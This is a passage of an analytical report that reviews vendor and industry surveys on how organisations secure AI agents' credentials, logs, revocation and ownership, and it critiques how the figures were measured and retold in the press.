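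Greene reports that 59% of organisations in SANS's data rotate fewer than half of their machine credentials every 90 days. The data don't support SANS Institute's own summary, which states that 92% fail to rotate the majority, or the press's version, that 92% fail to rotate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that another 15% don't know their rate. Those two groups and the 8% outside SANS's figure add up to 82%, and the other 18% or so presumably rotate between half and three-quarters, which is a majority.

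Survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security* (2026) reports that 34% of organisations regularly rotate or audit their machine identities and 11% do so continually. A company that reviews its machine accounts once a year but never changes their passwords could count itself among the 34%.

The Cloud Security Alliance ran a separate survey for the identity vendor Strata, announced on 5 February (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). In the survey, 44% of organisations relied on static API keys for agents (Strata Identity, *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026*, 2026). Rotation matters more for these keys than for credentials that expire within an hour.

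### Tool-call logs

Survey questions about tool-call logs seem to be rare, and none of these surveys establishes how many organisations record each call with its inputs, result and policy decision. The closest question in Postman's survey was about monitoring or auditing agents' activity, which 21.8% of organisations did, but that might include checking a chart of errors once a week. SANS included audit trails in its list of controls for agents, and no control on that list was in use at more than 40% of organisations.

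The Alliance asked which controls apply to agents' high-impact actions, and 39% chose "logging and post-action monitoring only". The word "only" makes this figure nearly useless as a measure of logging. A company that requires human approval and also keeps excellent logs might well have skipped that answer, and one that chose it may log very little.

Questions about tracing an agent's actions give a better indication, though the results again depend on how strong an answer must be to count. In the Alliance's survey for Aembit, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or to whoever started them, but only 25% agreed strongly. On another question, 32% said they could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. In the Strata survey, 28% said they could trace actions back to a human sponsor in all their environments.

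The share with a complete tool-call log is probably lower still, because tracing an action to its initiator takes only a name and a time. A company could pass all three tracing questions without keeping any tool-call results, but the manufacturer needed the result of an ordinary lookup to explain its overpayment to Alder Paper.

### Revoking access

About two in three organisations believe they could cut off a misbehaving agent quickly. In the Alliance's survey, 29% were very confident and 35% moderately confident. Asked how, 49% said they would disable the agent's identity, 49% would revoke its active tokens, 42% would shut down the computing environment it runs in, and 33% would change its permissions in real time. Only 7% had no clear mechanism.

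Since 43% of the same organisations have shared accounts, at most 49% could disable one agent's identity without stopping other programs.

Surveys of routine practice suggest less readiness. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Some organisations could revoke a credential at once but needed more time to end a running session. Pogorelec reports that only 9% of the organisations in Postman's survey had a process for retiring an agent.

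Akeyless reports that 61% of its respondents had revoked or rotated an agent's credentials because they suspected exposure. Respondents estimated that finding a compromised agent took 14 hours on average and that containing and repairing the damage took nearly a week. The second estimate includes repairs, so it doesn't show how long the agent kept its access.

### Counts from live systems

Two vendors have published figures from systems they monitor, so the figures don't depend on what staff believe. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production environments over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that 19% of them used keys or tokens that never expire and were stored in the agent's own configuration. In the Strata survey, 44% of organisations use static keys. The two figures are compatible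 because the survey counts organisations rather than agents, so an organisation with one such key among 50 agents is included in the 44%.

Arrakis also found that 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, though their credentials and connections still worked. Some of these may run only quarterly, but they would still have run within 180 days, so the 44% that had been idle that long are a better estimate of how many agents companies have forgotten. Anyone outside the organisation could start about a quarter of the dormant agents, because the web addresses that trigger them required no authentication.

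The scan found at least one exposure in 82% of agents, but that figure needs careful reading. Most of those agents had the same exposure. Of all the agents, 70% had a connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive, and 99.4% of those had no verified software checking the data that leaves through it. "Verified" presumably means that Arrakis could confirm the protection, so a company with a safeguard the scanner didn't recognise would also count as exposed.

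Nudge Security, which monitors companies' use of cloud software, bases its figures on anonymised data from its customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports that some platforms give agents their own accounts, but agents often run on the permissions or key of the employee who set them up. That supports the Alliance's survey, in which 31% said their agents use a human identity, but Nudge's finding doesn't include a percentage.

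Observation removes one source of error, but both vendors looked only at their own customers, who had bought a product for finding such problems. These companies may be more careful than average or may have bought it after an incident, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Arrakis also counted agents, so a few large customers could account for much of the total. Even so, a count of agents is closer to the ideal measure than a survey of organisations, and an outside auditor could repeat it.

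### Figures that changed in the retelling

The most misleading published number is SANS's 76%, the share of organisations that reported growth in their machine identities. Infosecurity Magazine's headline attributes a "76% increase" in those identities to AI agents, although the article gives the figure correctly. The 76% includes any organisation that reported growth, whether it went from 1,000 service accounts to 1,001 or tripled its total. The question covered all kinds of machine identity, so the result can't show how much of the growth came from AI. Greene's page gives 75%, a negligible difference.

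The Alliance's findings also changed as they were repeated. Baron reports that 68% of organisations could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. That figure includes every organisation that gave any answer below the top one, and some of them may distinguish the two fairly well. The report's own summary says these organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" the two. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* replaces organisations with workers and says they can't identify agents' actions at all. The same article says 85% of organisations use agents in production. Baron reports that 15% don't use them in production, but also that 18% use no agents at all, so the share using them in production can't be above 82%.

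Two accounts of Postman's survey give the same figure for different measures of "API-first" companies, which design the interface before the software around it. Pogorelec reports that 43.2% of these companies let agents share ordinary credentials, while ITmedia reports that 43.2% of them run agents in production. The match could be a coincidence, but one writer may have used the wrong number, so the claim that better-organised companies share more keys needs checking against Postman's own tables.

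### How far to trust the surveys

Aembit, Semperis, Postman, Akeyless, Delinea, 1Password and Strata all sell products that would help with the problems their surveys describe. This probably affects the choice of questions more than the answers. For example, Semperis, which sells recovery software, asked whether companies could regain control of their sign-on systems if an agent exposed an administrator's credentials, and only 32% were very confident. The SANS survey is the best check on this bias because its sponsors had no part in the design. Its respondents also reported weak controls, with none of the safeguards for agents above 40%.

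People choose whether to answer surveys, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. If the Alliance's 228 respondents were a random sample, the 36% figure for dedicated identities would have a margin of error of about six points. Postman's 8,953 respondents would give a margin of about one point. Neither sample is random, so these margins don't account for differences between the people who answered and everyone else. Staff who follow agent security closely may work for better-prepared companies, or may have answered because of a bad experience.

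Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. According to Pogorelec, Postman's researchers warn that their API-first group leans towards executives and directors, whose view may not match what their teams do. Broad questions make this worse because a manager can truthfully say yes without knowing the details. Akamai's *API Security Risks in Commerce* reports that many retailers say they have a full list of their APIs, but very few know which ones return sensitive data.

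It is also unclear what respondents counted as an agent. In the Alliance's survey, 63% agreed that teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently. SANS asked about "agentic AI or automations that require credentials", which could include a nightly backup script, so its finding that 73% of organisations use them doesn't measure AI adoption. Nudge counted agents that employees build inside project trackers and customer databases, which a security manager may not know about. None of these definitions makes clear whether an AI workflow with steps fixed in code counts.

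The largest gap is the lack of repeated measurements of these controls. The Alliance's surveys for Aembit and Strata asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. Postman repeats its survey every year, and the share of respondents worried about AI-powered attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.3%, but that doesn't show whether their organisations have controls. Nudge Security (2026) found Anthropic's products in 77.8% of its customers' organisations in February, and the November edition found them in 94.5%. Those figures track AI adoption, and there is no matching series on whether companies secure the AI they adopt.

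Surveys suggest that roughly a third of organisations give at least some agents their own identity. The shares with strict versions of the other controls are mostly lower, and the share of workflows that have all the controls is unknown. Researchers could improve these estimates at little extra cost by asking respondents to pick one production workflow at random, look up its account and answer only for that workflow.

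### Why adoption is slow

Responsibility for agents' access is split among several teams. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked who mainly decides how agents sign in and what they can open, 28% of respondents chose the security team, 21% developers or engineers, 19% the IT department and 9% the identity team, while another 9% had no clear owner. The Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI* reports a different survey, in which 51% of organisations had no clear ownership or accountability for AI identities. The two figures may differ because a respondent can name the team that does most of the work and still find accountability unclear.

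When ownership is divided, an engineer who builds the manufacturer's invoice workflow can set up the model and its tools alone, but needs the database team to create a new account and the security team to approve it, while the shared account already works. Baron suggests that teams without a single responsible owner fall back on existing accounts in this way. This is plausible, but the published figures don't show whether organisations with a clear owner do better.

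These controls also take engineering time. The Alliance asked how long it takes to implement and maintain sign-in and credential handling for a typical agent. Of those surveyed, 17% said less than a day, 23% said one to three days, 20% said four to ten days, 7% said more than ten days and 32% didn't know. The median estimate was one to three days. At two days each, the manufacturer's two workflows would take four days. A company with 200 workflows would need 400 working days, or nearly two people for a year, unless it automates the work. Most guidance is voluntary, so a manager can usually postpone the work without breaking a rule.

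Many of the processes in use were designed for people. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports SANS's view that manual access reviews and accounts issued by request ticket can't keep up with large numbers of programs. Sarah Cecchetti of Semperis points out that an agent may exist for only 30 seconds, so giving each one an entry in the staff directory could expand it to hundreds of times its normal size. She also sees serious drawbacks in using a separate system. Registering each workflow instead of each run would avoid most of the directory's growth.

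Staff under pressure also take shortcuts. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees had at some point used AI tools on work systems without approval, and Akeyless reports that many organisations acknowledge their developers bypass identity controls to keep systems running. 1Password found that about a quarter of developers write credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. Employees can now build agents inside everyday office software in minutes, often giving the agent their own access with a single click, and the security team may not know there is an agent to review.

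SANS found that fear of outages is a common reason for leaving old credentials in place, because changing one can break the services that use it. The fear is reasonable, as a network administrator in 1Password's survey described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. The cause took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no audit trail for accounts used by software.

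Shared credentials make this worse. If nobody knows which programs use a password, changing it could stop any of them, so the password stays the same and more programs come to depend on it. The manufacturer can fix this by creating the two new accounts while the old one still works, moving each workflow to a new account, and checking the database's records for a month for any other sign-ins to the old account before disabling it.
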